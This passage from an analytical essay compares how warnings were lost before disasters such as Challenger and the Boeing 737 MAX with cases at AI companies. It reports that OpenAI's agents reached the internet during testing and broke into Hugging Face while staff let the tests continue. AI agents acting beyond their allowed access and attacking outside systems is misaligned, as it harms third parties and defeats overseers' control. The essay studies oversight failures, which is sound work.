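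Both ideas fit the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when staff dealt with one warning sign after another and let the tests continue. Each step may have looked reasonable at the time, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know what the signs meant together. But seven weeks is a short time for anything to become normal, so poor communication was probably the larger cause.

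At Boeing, structural secrecy explains how several FAA offices each came to know only part of the truth about the software. Normalised deviance explains less, because although staff copied one worrying test result from document to document without changing the hazard rating, they had no series of narrow escapes to get used to.

The shuttle programme also offers something close to a control group. When NASA found faulty wiring and cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle, it stopped launches, sometimes for months. It was under the same schedule and budget pressure, but its engineers had classed these faults as dangerous. This supports Vaughan's view that the classification mattered more than a general willingness to gamble. The board's agreement with her is weaker support, because she wrote most of the chapter in question.

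Her account can also seem to excuse everyone involved. The board insisted that individuals remain accountable, and the commission was "troubled" by a tendency at Mulloy's centre to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, which Reinartz could have done by telephone.

### What is particular to advanced technology

Companies building frontier AI seem to have special reasons to keep findings to themselves, but most of those reasons also apply to older industries.

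Often only insiders can do the analysis. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one or its records. Boeing's simulator results and Meta's user data were just as private. The Medicare estimate was the exception. Two offices could make the same calculation, so the gap between their results eventually became public.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of risk. Anthropic's "low" has no number attached. The nuclear industry was in the same position in 1965, when the AEC's consultants failed to produce a usable probability, and a better method took another decade. The lack of a measure therefore seems typical of young technologies. It makes both kinds of error easier, because a manager can dismiss a warning as speculation and a worried employee can't show how large the danger is.

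Competition explains only some of these cases. Boeing was racing Airbus, and OpenAI's executives cited a release date, but the AEC and the Medicare agency also withheld figures and had no rival firms to beat. All four had a timetable to meet, whether or not competition had set it.

The evidence that regulators lack staff comes from aviation and space. The FAA left most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing because it had too few specialists. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA cut the staff who oversaw its contractors while relying more on the contractors' engineering judgement. In the AI cases, no regulator is known to have received a finding that it lacked the staff to read. AI regulators may well be short of experts, but so far the clearer problem is that few findings must be reported to them, and they have little power to act on those they receive.

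It is well established that the harm may not yet be illegal, but the same was true of cigarettes for decades.

Two features of the OpenAI case look new among these cases. First, OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, so a regulator that waits for a product launch would have been too late. Brookhaven's figures and Boeing's test result concerned products that somebody still had to insure or approve. Second, the harm came quickly. Boeing's simulator study preceded the first crash by about six years, but the attack on Hugging Face came only 46 days after the first sign that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet. Quarterly company reports, like the summaries California requires, could easily arrive after such an episode was over.

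### The warnings that did not come true

These warnings may deserve less credit than they seem to. Flyvbjerg lists hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable, among the most common errors in judging projects. After a disaster, investigators search hundreds of thousands of pages and find the one that seems to have predicted it, but nobody looks for warnings about disasters that never happened.

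NASA's managers had some grounds for their position that night in 1986. Soot had got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C), so cold was evidently not the whole explanation. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Mulloy testified that managers at his level settled many problems without taking them to Aldrich. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the accident board replied that this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent.

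Suppose a programme's staff raise 200 warnings a year and one of them is right. A director who stopped work for a week over each would get nothing else done. Reading a page about each, at ten minutes a page, would take about 33 hours a year. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to failing to act on a warning than to failing to pass it on. It is still some reason not to pass everything on, since a director skimming 200 pages might miss the one that matters. Thiokol's warning would probably have stood out, because by Lund's account the company usually had to defend its readiness to fly.

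The objection applies more to some of the eight cases than to others, depending on how people found the documents. It is strongest against Boeing's test result, the reviewers' fears about the Tumbler Ridge killer and the emails at OpenAI, because a disaster prompted people to look for all three. OpenAI's staff were also alarmed by a teenager in Texas who, as far as they know, has hurt nobody. The objection hardly affects the Medicare case, because the complaint about Scully concerns requests he refused before anyone knew how the forecast would turn out.

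A deeper problem is that all eight cases are on the list because something went wrong and outsiders heard about it, just as Beri and Baker could sample only whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. Nobody has counted the analyses that reached the right person in time. Deadlines and comforting public statements may be just as common in those cases, and if so, they would not explain why other analyses failed to get through. OpenAI itself held back a model in September 2026 because its researchers had raised security concerns, and it presumably had a release date planned.

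*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) comes closest to solving this problem. The book, first published in 1996, follows the decisions about the seals from 1981 onwards, including years of flights that landed safely, and returns to the eve of the launch only near the end. A similar study of an AI company would need its internal warnings from an ordinary year, including those that came to nothing, and so far no company has given a researcher access to such records.
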